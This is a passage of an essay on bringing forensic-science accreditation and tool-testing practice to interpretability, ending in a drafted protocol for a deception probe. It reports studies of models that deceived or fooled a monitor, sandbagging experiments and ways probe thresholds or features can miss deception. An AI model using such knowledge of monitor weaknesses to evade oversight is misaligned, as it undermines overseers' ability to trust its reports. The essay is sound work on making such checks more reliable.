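A scope entry for interpretability could start from the columns in ANAB's certificate. The invented entry below covers one probe for evaluation awareness. The first four rows follow ANAB's format, and the last three are additions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discipline | Language model internals |
| Component or parameter | Qualitative determination: whether the model represents a session as a test |
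| Item | Activations from Model X, release 2.1, recorded at the end of each user turn in English coding sessions of up to 50,000 tokens |
| Key equipment or technology | Linear probe EA-7, reading layer 40, with a fixed threshold |
| Permitted conclusion | "The probe flagged this turn", with the hit rate and false alarm rate from the current validation study |
| Not covered | Other languages and types of session; claims that awareness changed the model's behaviour; claims that a model is unaware because the probe flagged nothing |
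| Expires | When the model's weights, the probe or the threshold change, or after 12 months |

The entry for a probe is much narrower than the one for firearms in Washington, because a probe works on only one model, while a microscope works on any cartridge case. Letting a laboratory change methods without notice, as ANAB does, would be risky here because a retrained probe is in effect a new instrument.

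The expiry rule would be expensive, and no accreditor could send assessors for every new release. As a workable compromise, the accreditor could assess once a year whether the team is competent to validate this type of probe. The team would then publish new error rates for each release, and the entry would stay suspended until it did. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

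### Developers that test their own models

A developer that reports on its model's internals usually built the model and the probe, chose the threshold and wrote the conclusion. It also loses money if the result delays a release. A police laboratory has a weaker conflict of interest, because the police did not create what it examines.

ISO/IEC 17025 would not disqualify such a team. ISO/IEC 17020, the related standard for inspection bodies, has a category for units in the same organization as the investigators who use their results. An accredited in-house team would need safeguards, such as a manager outside the product division and a rule that nobody in that division may edit the team's findings. These safeguards would be worth having, but Washington's laboratory had far more formal independence than any developer's team could have, and its managers still defended a wrong result.

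In Washington and Colorado, the problem came to light when someone outside the usual chain of review went back to the original material. The prosecutors' examiner could put the same cartridge cases under another microscope, but outsiders cannot re-examine a closed model unless its developer lets them. An embedded evaluator would therefore be most useful for picking published interpretability results at random and rerunning them from the stored weights and transcripts. The developer should not know in advance which results the evaluator will choose, and the evaluator should be free to publish its findings without the developer's approval.

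## Testing forensic software tools version by version

An evaluator who reruns a stored interpretability result may get a different answer because someone has updated the software. Digital forensics, the branch of forensic science most like interpretability, has the same problem. Its examiners recover and interpret data from phones, computers, cameras and cars. Their tools are mostly software, and the devices and apps they examine change constantly. Gareth Davies, a lecturer who has advised the regulator for England and Wales, told the trade website Forensic Focus that an update over a weekend can stop examiners from doing something they could do on Friday (*Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization*).

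### How NIST tests a forensic tool

NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme (CFTT) tests one class of tool at a time, such as disk imaging programs, which copy everything on a drive so that examiners can work on the copy. NIST described the approach in *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001) and the current steps in *Methodology Overview* (2017).

A steering committee from law enforcement chooses which class of tools to test and which tools within it. NIST and law enforcement staff then write a specification of what any tool in that class must do, and examiners and members of the public comment on it. For disk imaging, the main requirements were that the tool make a complete copy, leave the original unaltered, log read and write errors, and come with correct documentation.

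The staff then turn the requirements into test assertions, statements that a tester can check after running a test. Each assertion leads to one or more test cases. As NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* explains, a test case consists of a detailed procedure and the expected result. Testers know the expected result because they prepare the data themselves.

NIST obtains the tool, reads its documentation, picks the test cases that fit its features and runs them. The steering committee and the vendor review the test report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

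In a hypothetical case, testers check the assertion "The copy contains every sector of the original drive". A sector is a small, fixed-size block of storage. The testers write a different number into every sector of two drives, one with 1,000,000 sectors and one with 1,000,001, then copy both with version 4.2 of a program. The copy of the smaller drive is complete, but the copy of the larger one lacks its last sector, because the program reads sectors in pairs and drops any left over. Testers who used only drives with an even number of sectors would never have found this fault, however many drives they copied.

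The report would describe the fault, the conditions that produce it and the version tested. It would not be evidence about version 4.3, because the vendor may have fixed the fault or introduced another. Vendors can ask NIST to test a tool, but the committee decides which tools to test, so a laboratory may well be using a version that NIST has never examined.

The test harness, the software that runs the tests and measures the results, also needs checking. A presentation by NIST (2017) lists a validated harness among the things needed for a report. If the harness miscounts sectors, a good tool could fail the test or a bad one could pass.

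### Compulsory accreditation in England and Wales

England and Wales have required digital forensics units to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation since 2017, and the requirement became legally enforceable in 2023. Tully, Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe the early experience in *Quality standards for digital forensics*. Gillian Tully was the Forensic Science Regulator at the time. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026), many organizations made little effort until the law took effect.

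Practitioners mostly wanted a standard but doubted that ISO/IEC 17025 was the right one. In a survey that Forensic Focus dates to 2018, nearly 62 percent of respondents agreed that the field needed formal standardization. Only 7 percent thought ISO/IEC 17025 covered everything necessary, and a third disagreed. 16 percent expected it to improve their own organization.

Respondents complained that accreditation was expensive and slow, that every laboratory was "going it alone", and that examiners spent time checking boxes instead of working on cases. Davies said implementing the rules was a full-time job for several people in some laboratories. Sommer (2018) argued that formal standards for digital forensics may not always be practical or worth the money.

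The Regulator replied in a report published in January 2021 that "the requirements are not themselves bureaucratic", though an organization might implement them bureaucratically. The report also described an organization where standard methods and training had led to fewer requests from prosecutors for extra work, fewer defence challenges and fewer court appearances. That is encouraging, but it is one example, chosen by the office that sets the requirements.

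The Regulator's reply is reasonable for a single laboratory, but it doesn't answer the complaint about duplication. In the latest survey, 39 police forces reported extracting or analysing data from storage devices. If each one validates the same program separately, they do much of the same work 39 times for every release. Some forces have begun to share their validation work, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has been preparing data sets with known contents for them to use. These would have been useful before 2017.

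A more serious objection is that accreditation may not show whether methods work. Researchers at the University of York (2018) studied digital forensic laboratories in England and Wales and concluded that the regulatory system may lack proof that the laboratories' methods are accurate. Marshall (2022), in *Digital Evidence Regulation*, argued that the current approach to validation may give false assurance that tools and methods meet their technical requirements.

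Uptake has been slow. The table gives the Regulator's estimates of the share of casework that complied with the statutory code.

| Digital activity | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting and analysing data from storage devices | 19% | 37% | 33% |
| Recovering and processing CCTV footage | 22% | 21% | 59% |
| Specialist video recovery and analysis | 2% | 18% | 19% |
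| Technical audio work | 9% | 7% | 2% |

For DNA analysis, the 2025 figure was 99.99 percent. The digital figures are rough because the Regulator changed how it calculated them and only 80 of the 136 organizations on the survey platform responded in 2025. The Regulator also accepts a police framework as an alternative to accreditation for CCTV work, so the rise there does not mean that more laboratories are accredited. Even allowing for these problems, most casework on phones and computers was still non-compliant about eight years after the requirement began.

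Units were less likely to have validated methods than any other part of the quality system. In 2025, 58 percent of units reported validated methods for work on storage devices, while 81 percent said their equipment for this work was fit for purpose. For specialist video work, the figures were 27 and 76 percent. No organization was accredited for specialist analysis of video, as distinct from recovering it.

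Nearly half of the police units that formally assessed outside providers still sent work to some they had judged non-compliant, according to the minutes of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensic Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2025). Some specialist tasks had few or no compliant providers.

The rules are still changing. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* came into force in October 2025. The Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026) records that in February 2026 a member said laboratories sometimes put more effort into validation than the risk justified, and wanted clearer guidance on adopting another organization's validation.

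When the group next met, in May, no police force was accredited to examine devices at the scene. According to the minutes, also published as the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026), some organizations had delayed accreditation or withdrawn from it, partly because of data security rules written for computers kept off the internet. The Regulator's office intends a third version of the code to cover every activity the code defines, including several digital ones it does not yet cover.

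A regulator that wanted to accredit interpretability teams could apply this lesson by publishing shared test data before it set a deadline. Otherwise each developer would have to invent its own tests, and the regulator would have trouble comparing them.

### When an update calls for a new test

When a laboratory changes a validated method, ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to work out what the change affects and to validate the method again if the original validation no longer holds. In digital forensics, the change can come from a device maker, an app developer or the forensic tool's vendor. Davies warned that an update from any of them can cause a tool to confuse senders with recipients or get dates and times wrong.

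The number of combinations grows quickly. A laboratory that uses two extraction tools on phones with five operating system versions and 20 apps has 2 × 5 × 20 = 200 combinations to consider. An update to one app affects 10 of them, and an update to one tool affects 100. Few laboratories could repeat every test after each update.

Whether a laboratory needs a full or a limited retest depends on how much of the tool the change could affect. If a vendor changes only the layout of printed reports, the laboratory can process a phone with known contents and check that the report still lists the same messages. If the vendor changes how the tool decodes deleted messages, the laboratory needs to repeat all its tests of deleted messages on every operating system it covers. If the vendor does not explain what changed, the laboratory has no basis for a limited retest.

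A limited retest should also include a fixed set of data unrelated to the announced change, because updates can have side effects. The laboratory runs the old and new versions on this data and compares the outputs. An unexplained difference is a reason to do the full retest.

UKAS took a similar shortcut when the code itself changed, moving 60 of 63 organizations, across all forensic fields, to version 2 of the code after a desk review, according to the Forensic Science Regulator (2025).

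Cases sometimes depend on a new device for which no validated method exists. Davies suggested that police treat data from unvalidated methods as intelligence, which can guide an investigation, rather than as evidence. Interpretability teams could likewise use a new tool to choose which transcripts to read, but not cite its output in support of a safety claim until they had validated the tool.

### Three test assertions for an interpretability library

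Interpretability researchers often use shared code libraries to record activations, apply probes and sparse autoencoders, and intervene on a model. A body like NIST could test a public code library the way CFTT tests an imaging program. It might check assertions such as those below.

| Test assertion | Test case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The library returns the activations that the model computed at the stated layer and token. | Testers set a tiny network's weights by hand and run texts of different lengths through it together. | Every value matches the testers' own calculation, within a stated rounding error. |
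| An intervention directly changes only the stated activations. | Testers replace the activations at layer 6, token 12, in a 10-layer model reading 20 tokens. | The activations at that point take the new values. Nothing changes at any point that the intervention cannot influence. |
| The library reports an error if a probe or dictionary does not belong to the model and layer in use. | Testers apply a dictionary trained on layer 6 to activations from layer 7. | The library gives an error message and no scores. |

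The texts differ in length to test how a library handles padding, the blank tokens usually added to shorter texts so that several can be processed together. A library that mishandles this padding may return the activations of the wrong token. Anthropic built its test-awareness probe for Claude Sonnet 5 from the last tokens of two sentences of different lengths, so such a mistake could have produced a different probe without causing a visible error.

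The second assertion needs the word "directly" because the model computes later activations from earlier ones. In a standard language model, a change can affect only later layers, and only at the same token or later tokens. The test case has 10 layers and 20 tokens, which gives 200 combinations of layer and token. Replacing the activations at layer 6, token 12, can affect that point and tokens 12 to 20 in each of the last four layers, or 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 combinations. The other 163 must stay the same. Testers should then run the model again without the intervention to check that the library has removed it, because an intervention left in place would spoil every later comparison.

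The third assertion resembles the requirement that an imaging tool log its errors. Activations from neighbouring layers usually have the same length, so a library can apply the wrong dictionary without crashing and produce plausible but meaningless scores.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

A change to the library affects the code, while a change to the model can affect what the code's output means, so the two need different retests.

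| Change | Retest of the code | Retest of what the output means |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights from a new training run | All test assertions on the new model | Full: build new probes and dictionaries and measure their error rates |
| Further fine-tuning of the same model | The assertions about reading and changing activations | Limited: measure the existing tool's error rates on a labelled sample, then do a full retest if they exceed a limit set in advance |
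| A retrained dictionary | Loading the dictionary and rejecting mismatched layers | Full: label the features again and test every label used as evidence |
| A library update | All test assertions, plus a comparison of old and new scores on stored transcripts | None if the scores agree within rounding error; otherwise find the cause and retest whatever it affects |

A library update is the easiest change to test because the developer can keep the old weights and transcripts, run both versions of the library on them, and compare the results. If the scores, thresholds and interventions have not changed, the old error rates still apply. A phone forensics laboratory can do the same with stored data, but it cannot control whether the next phone it receives runs a new operating system.

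A retrained dictionary needs a full retest even if the model has not changed, because the numbers that identify features are arbitrary. Feature 512 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to feature 512 in the old one.

Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it may change the concept a probe measures while barely changing the average activation. The developer should therefore draw the labelled sample from both ordinary text and the kinds of text the fine-tuning was meant to affect. Anthropic's April steering experiment and September readouts both came from early versions of its models, so Anthropic would have to repeat at least part of each study on the released weights under the rule in the table.

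### Correct code and correct conclusions

A library can pass every test assertion and still support a false conclusion. Davies said controlled tests had shown that some vehicle systems record events incorrectly. An extraction tool could copy such a record perfectly, and a court would get the wrong account of what the driver did. Similarly, a library could calculate the Sonnet 5 probe's score correctly even if the probe measured the wrong concept. Only experiments on transcripts with known answers can address that problem.

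Marshall said in Forensic Focus' *Angus Marshall, Digital Forensic Scientist* that "even a broken tool can be used in a valid process" if the process allows for the tool's errors. For example, a laboratory that knew that the invented imaging program missed the last sector could copy that sector with another tool. A fault listed in a CFTT report therefore need not rule out every result from that version, but the laboratory has to know about the fault and show that its procedure deals with it.

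The specialist group that met in May discussed AI tools for examining digital evidence and thought that classification tasks might be easier to assess than open-ended questions. Interpretability tools differ in the same way. A tester can write down the expected score of a probe, but a verbalizer describes activations in English, and no single description is the correct one. Test assertions can show that the verbalizer received the right activations and used the stated settings. People who do not know the hoped-for answer would then have to judge the verbalizer's descriptions against cases with known answers.

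The group also wanted forensic units to record prompts, outputs and the decisions based on them. A developer that uses a verbalizer should likewise store the full text of every description, including those that did not mention the concept the developer was looking for.

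## What a written protocol for a probe or sparse autoencoder would contain

A forensic laboratory's protocol covers one kind of test, such as measuring the alcohol in a blood sample. Interpretability researchers proposed several sets of rules in 2026. Most are for judging research papers, but they contain much of what a protocol for a single test would need.

### Proposals from 2026

Lan and colleagues propose a platform for continuous review. It would hold material that seldom gets into papers, such as failed replications, negative results and objections to a single plot. When the same lesson kept coming up, users would propose it as a guideline and debate it on its own page, with links to the experiments on each side. Other tools would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed an assumption was false, the platform would mark any claim that depends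 on it as doubtful and alert the people following that claim.

The first guidelines are short. They include trying a method on a random model, reporting the cases where it fails, and following a probe with an intervention. Lan and colleagues want to keep such rules minimal, warning of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist". Forensic scientists made the same complaint about the bloodstain standards, but only after the standards were published. The platform had no users when the paper appeared, and according to the paper, nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it.

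In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues call this proposal and a similar one "largely conceptual". This is partly self-criticism, since Lan and Barez are authors of both papers. The survey proposes a five-step procedure: define the scope, choose baselines, run the method with different random seeds and settings, evaluate it, and report the results, including failures. The evaluation covers five things: whether the method attributes the behaviour to the right parts of the model, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether the result holds on a rerun, whether interventions confirm it, and whether people can use the explanation. Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis and that a full evaluation may cost too much for large studies.

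In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu examined the assumptions behind causal claims. Suppose a researcher patches one component of a model and the answer changes. To conclude that this component normally does the task, the researcher must assume that the patch did not activate another route to the answer. Lin and Liu searched ten well-known papers for statements of such assumptions. None had a section listing them, and eight used a test score, such as the size of the effect, wholly or partly in place of an argument for why the score identified the cause.

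Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field. Two people then coded 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none of those had a section on assumptions either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the full papers had such a section. Whatever the counts, there is a case for disclosure because readers cannot check an unwritten assumption. Lin and Liu would require authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. They recognize that authors could fill such a section with boilerplate.

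The mechanistic-validity framework, which borrows criteria from neuroscience, pharmacology and other fields, gives sparse autoencoders a harsher assessment. Its *Case Study* of SAE features rates the typical feature "weak" on all five sets of criteria and places features as a class in the two lowest tiers of evidence. One objection is that the evidence is circular, because researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then cite the same texts to show that the name is right. Another is that steering experiments often push a feature to between five and ten times its usual strength, which may not show what it does in normal use. The ratings are judgements about published work, not new measurements, and the *Case Study* acknowledges that many features may be real.

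### A protocol for one deception probe

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe to support the system card claim that "this model did not represent its answers as deceptive in this evaluation". The ten draft clauses below would govern the probe test. Each is marked as writable today or awaiting evidence.

> 1. **Permitted claim (can be written today).** The developer shall name the kind of deception used to validate the probe. After a negative result, the developer may report only how many answers the probe flagged, how many it would flag in an honest run of the same size, and how much deception of the named kind the test could have missed.

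The first clause therefore rules out the sentence the developer wanted to publish. A model might represent deception in a form the probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues list two related misuses of probes: concluding that a model does not encode a property because a probe for it performed poorly, and judging a model's safety from probe results. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues go further and would use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter.

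That is too strict for a detection test. Barez and colleagues themselves describe a successful detector for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. Researchers built it from pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Its AUROC was above 99 percent, where 50 percent is no better than guessing, so a randomly chosen triggered prompt nearly always scored higher than an untriggered one. The detector worked even though no one had shown that the model used the information the detector read, so a claim limited to detection doesn't need Lin and Liu's causal assumptions.

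The developer has to name the kind of deception because probes do not transfer well between kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found no universal detector. On one dataset, matching the probe to the type of deception raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the mismatched probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

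> 2. Versions (writable today). The developer shall take all activations from the model it is assessing. It shall record the versions of the model, tokenizer, probe and code, and the data used to build the probe. It shall also record the layer, token positions and threshold, and give a reason for each.

A protocol should state which model the probe reads and which model produced the transcripts, because they can differ. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, ran a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash while that model reread transcripts of what Google's Gemini had done. This can help an auditor find suspicious transcripts, but it shows how GLM represents Gemini's conduct, not how Gemini represented it.

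A protocol should record token positions because researchers sometimes build a probe at one position and apply it at another. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) built an "intent" probe from two pairs of prompts, using the last token of a yes or no answer, and applied it to the last token before the model began to answer. Two other probes in the same study used seven scenarios instead of the two pairs of prompts. Each choice may be reasonable, but a reader who knew only that the study used "a deception probe" could not reproduce any of the probes.

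> 3. Reference models (awaiting evidence). The developer shall run the probe, with the same threshold, on two copies of the assessed model, one trained to deceive in the named way and one serving as a control. Both shall be made by a recognized recipe.
>
> 4. Validation data (awaiting evidence). The developer shall measure the probe's error rates on answers from the assessed model that independent labellers have classed as deceptive or honest under a published definition. Some of these answers shall differ in topic and format from those used to build the probe.

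No recognized procedure exists for clause 3. Sharkey and colleagues found no consensus in early 2025 on which networks researchers should share as standard test models. Clause 4 has a deeper problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief for some purpose.

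One case is a model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The model fooled its monitor, but it might have planned to do so or merely acquired a habit of harsh wording. If a probe didn't fire on these summaries, it might have missed deception, or there might have been none to detect.

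Role play is another source of doubt, because a model that follows an instruction to play a liar may not intend to mislead anyone. Labellers could avoid the question of intent by counting only lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, but they would then need to know what it believes. Asking the same question in a neutral setting may not reveal this, because Smith and colleagues found that a prompt sometimes appears to change the model's belief, so that it gives two different answers honestly. Training a model to deceive doesn't remove the difficulty, since its makers know what it does but not why.

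A developer could still provisionally apply both clauses to a narrow category, such as cases where a prompt tells the model to lie about well-known facts. The developer would have to state that category in the permitted claim, and it is far from what most readers of a system card fear.

> 5. Controls (writable today). The developer shall report how often the probe flags ordinary conversations, fiction, and honest answers that share the wording or format of deceptive ones. It shall also report the accuracy of a probe of the same design trained on shuffled labels.

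In the sandbagging game, one model set off the deception probes with a harmless habit of using double negatives, and another did so by repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors could see what was triggering the probes but could not correct for it to find out whether there was a real signal underneath. They had already tested the probes on held-out data similar to the training data, and checked that scores rose when they told a model to sandbag. Neither check showed whether the probes had picked up the right concept. So a control like this can show that a probe is unreliable on a certain kind of text without making it usable there.

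> 6. Acceptance criteria (writable today). Before running the probe on the evaluation, the developer shall file a dated plan with someone outside the team. The plan shall state the probe's threshold, the lowest detection rate and highest false alarm rate the developer will accept, the unit the developer will count, and the number of flags required for a positive result.

*AgentDecept* shows why it matters when the threshold was chosen. Its probe for falsification had a high AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive transcripts with a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent with a stricter threshold that flagged 1 percent. A developer that chose the threshold after running the probe could pick the stricter one and truthfully report that the probe flagged very little. The units matter too, because a reader cannot tell how many honest transcripts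 the probe would flag when detection rates count whole transcripts and false alarm rates count single turns.

The plan also needs to state how many flags across the whole evaluation count as a positive result. Suppose a probe flags 2 percent of honest answers and the evaluation has 500 answers. An honest model would produce about 10 flags (500 × 0.02), so the developer can't require zero flags. If the answers are independent, an honest model would produce 16 or more flags less than 5 percent of the time, so 16 is a reasonable threshold.

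A model that lied in five answers would produce about 14 flags (5 × 0.9 + 495 × 0.02), and the test would be negative more often than not. The model would have to lie in about 13 answers for the test to be positive 95 percent of the time, or in about 70 if the probe detected only 20 percent of lies. The permitted claim therefore has to include how much deception the test could miss. A single carefully placed lie may matter most, and a count of flags would hardly ever reveal it.

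A committee could require such a plan now, although it could not yet say what detection rate is good enough. Developers would not have to invent the format, because *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, cites a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance.

> 7. Invalidity (can be written today). The developer shall declare the test invalid if the probe fails an acceptance criterion, if it flags any control more often than the plan allows, if a version differs from the record, or if more than 1 percent of answers have no score. The developer shall publish invalid tests.

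A testing pipeline can have faults that don't show in its results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe several from their own work on safety benchmarks, in which they altered the questions to see whether two models' scores changed. One alteration changed the style of the answer labels, but the scoring program built its own prompts without that change, so on two benchmarks the models always received the original questions. The unchanged scores would have looked like evidence that the format made no difference. A developer could make the same mistake when paraphrasing answers to see whether a probe's score stays the same.

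> 8. Records (writable today). The developer shall keep the transcripts, the probe, the score of every answer whether flagged or not, and a list of every probe and threshold it tried.

The last item guards against selection bias. If a team builds 40 probes and keeps the one that does best on the validation data, that probe's validation results will overstate its performance, because part of its lead is luck. A reader who knows about the other 39 can ask for results on data that played no part in the choice. The stored scores would also supply the links between claims and evidence that Lan and colleagues want to trace.

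> 9. Review by a second person (writable today). A reviewer who did not help build the probe shall rerun the test from the records. The reviewer shall also read the flagged answers mixed with an equal number of unflagged ones, and note which appear deceptive before seeing the scores or the result.

Li and colleagues introduced one of their bugs while fixing another, and found it only by inspecting individual outputs as well as the totals after the rerun. A reviewer who reads individual answers can catch a similar fault in a probe, such as flagging only answers in one format. Reading helps less with deception that leaves no trace in the text, and detecting such deception is the reason to use a probe.

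> 10. Reporting words (writable today). The developer shall report the result in one of four fixed forms and shall check for invalidity first.

The table shows how the forms might read for the invented evaluation of 500 answers.

| Result | When it applies | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Any condition in clause 7 is met | "This test was not valid. The probe detected 71 percent of instructed lies in validation, and the plan required 90 percent." |
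| Positive | The flags reach the limit, and no control explains them | "The probe flagged 31 of 500 answers, against about 10 expected from an honest model. This calls for investigation and does not establish an intent to deceive." |
| Negative | The flags stay below the limit | "The probe flagged 9 of 500 answers, about as many as expected from an honest model. The test could not reliably detect instructed lies in fewer than 13 answers." |
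| Inconclusive | The flags reach the limit, but a known harmless pattern may explain them | "The probe flagged 24 of 500 answers. Fifteen contained double negatives, which also set off the probe in honest text. The result supports neither conclusion." |

The rule about checking for invalidity first comes from Li and colleagues. They gave each combination of model and benchmark the first status whose condition it met. Of their ten combinations, three were ineligible for the test, three had an unvalidated scoring method, two failed a numerical check and two were "exploratory". None could be "confirmatory", because they had not yet implemented two of their six checks.

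Similarly, a developer could produce impressive paperwork by following the eight clauses of the deception protocol that can be written today, and still not know whether its probe detects the deception people worry about. Every result, including negative ones, should therefore be labeled "exploratory" until a committee can complete clauses 3 and 4.

### What changes for an SAE feature

If the developer relied on a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" instead of a probe, most of the clauses would stay the same. But the developer would not have chosen the concept in advance, so they would also have to show that the label fits and that the feature is not an accident of one training run.

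Clause 4 would contain the earlier draft requirement on labels, in which two raters judge 600 passages against a written rule, with two additions. The developer should exclude the passages used to derive the label, to avoid the circularity that the *Case Study* describes. The developer should also include near misses, which for a deception feature would be sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions. A feature that responds to any untrue statement would fail to distinguish these from lies.

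A check that takes less work can come first. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, showed people four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and asked them to pick the odd one out without a label for the feature. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, and people averaged 64 percent over 105 features from a small language model, though about one feature in seven scored below 30 percent. The people were the researchers themselves, but a language model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a developer could automate the check.

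If raters cannot find the intruder, the feature has no clear theme and the developer does not need to test a label. Finding it shows only that the other passages have something in common. Raters might easily spot the intruder because the other passages all use formal legal language, and the label "deception" would still be wrong.

A general feature can also miss cases through what researchers call absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in its place. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because another feature is specific to that word. A deception feature could similarly fail to activate on a common type of lie, which would invalidate a claim that deception was absent. The developer can look for this by training a probe for the same concept and examining the answers that the probe flags but the feature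 doesn't.

The second training run is the bigger obstacle. When researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same data and change only the random seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary, so a deception feature may well be unstable if deception is rare in the training text. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one.

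A retraining clause could require the developer to train two more dictionaries with new seeds and look in each for the feature whose direction is closest to the original. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the best matches score 0.93 and 0.38. The developer repeats the evaluation with the first match. If the original feature flagged 40 answers and the match flags 36, including 33 of the same ones, the finding doesn't depend on the original dictionary. If the match flags only nine, it probably does. In either case, the developer has to report that the other new dictionary contained no such feature.

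| Clause | Change for an SAE feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted claim | Identify the feature by dictionary and number, and present the label as an interpretation | Writable today |
| 2. Versions | Add the dictionary's size, training data and random seed | Writable today |
| 4. Validation data | Test the label on new passages, including near misses | Writable today |
| 5. Controls | Compare with a probe to find cases the feature misses | Writable today |
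| 6. Acceptance criteria | Train two more dictionaries and report the matches | Writable today |
| 6. Acceptance criteria | Set the similarity and overlap that count as the same feature | Awaiting evidence |

These checks would make it laborious to use a feature to test for a concept the developer already has in mind. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for that purpose, because an autoencoder is mainly a tool for exploration. A developer could sensibly use features to discover behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, then build a probe for that behaviour and report its results under the protocol.

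### Who could write the standard

NIST is the obvious body to convene a public committee. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, according to the bibliography of *Evaluation Cards*. Regulators would be more likely to adopt reporting terms from a NIST committee than from a company. But the committee would need developers' help to run experiments on the most capable models, and it would have to work faster than OSAC and ASTM.

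An industry consortium would have that access from the start. Its members own the models, employ many of the people who know how the tools fail, and could agree on how to make altered copies without sharing their weights. But their conflict of interest would be greatest in the clauses that matter most to outsiders, since a generous definition of "negative" would help every member. Publishing the drafts would limit the effect of that conflict only if someone outside the consortium had the power to reject them.

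The research platform that Lan and colleagues propose would be the quickest to correct a mistake. Anyone could post a case in which a control failed, and users could change the guideline the same week. But the platform would be the least able to settle a dispute. They suggest letting votes decide which claims to hide, though users could choose to see everything. A vote among the laboratories in NIST's study of DNA mixtures would have hidden the right answer to the hardest case. Most users could also work only with models whose weights are public. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines and how a regulator would enforce them.

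Dividing the clauses among several groups would work better than having one author write them all. Researchers can develop the controls and the SAE checks on public models, where others can look for flaws. Developers would have to supply the reference models, and outside teams should try the recipes on public models before anyone relies on them. The NIST committee, with a limit on seats per employer, should write the permitted claim, the acceptance criteria, the conditions of invalidity and the reporting language. It could begin with the permitted claim and the reporting language, which require no new experiments and would fit on two pages.

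## Differences between forensic evidence and model internals

A permitted claim about a fingerprint is easy to write because everyone agrees on what it means for a finger to have left a mark. The finger either touched the glass or did not, and the organizers of a black-box study know which because they collected the prints. The claim "this model is deceptive" cannot be judged true or false until someone defines deception, and researchers disagree about the definition.

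### Contested definitions

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape alone. A dog that has learned to get into the garden by whining at the door misleads its owner, but perhaps only out of habit. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. People worry most about AI models that deceive as the poker player does, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the dog. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation. Few of the examples used to test deception probes have been checked this way.

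It can also be unclear what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used plausible prompts to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. With less plausible prompts from an honesty benchmark, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly again when asked to stop role-playing. "I am Qwen" might therefore be an honest mistake after one prompt and a pretence after another.

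One solution is to label only cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But a probe tested this way might detect only the written intention, and would then miss a model that kept its plan out of the text.

People disagree about when a driver is drunk, so legislators set a blood-alcohol limit and forensic laboratories measure drivers' blood alcohol. An interpretability committee could likewise define a narrow, measurable offence, such as a model making a false statement about something it answers correctly in a neutral setting. This is probably the best available way to handle contested terms, but it is incomplete because nobody has linked a probe's score to the risk of serious harm, as researchers have linked blood alcohol to the risk of a crash.

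### Several explanations of one network

Another problem with claims about how a network produces its behaviour is that several different explanations may meet the usual criteria for a good one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for each input separately whether it is 1 while the other is not, and accept either case.

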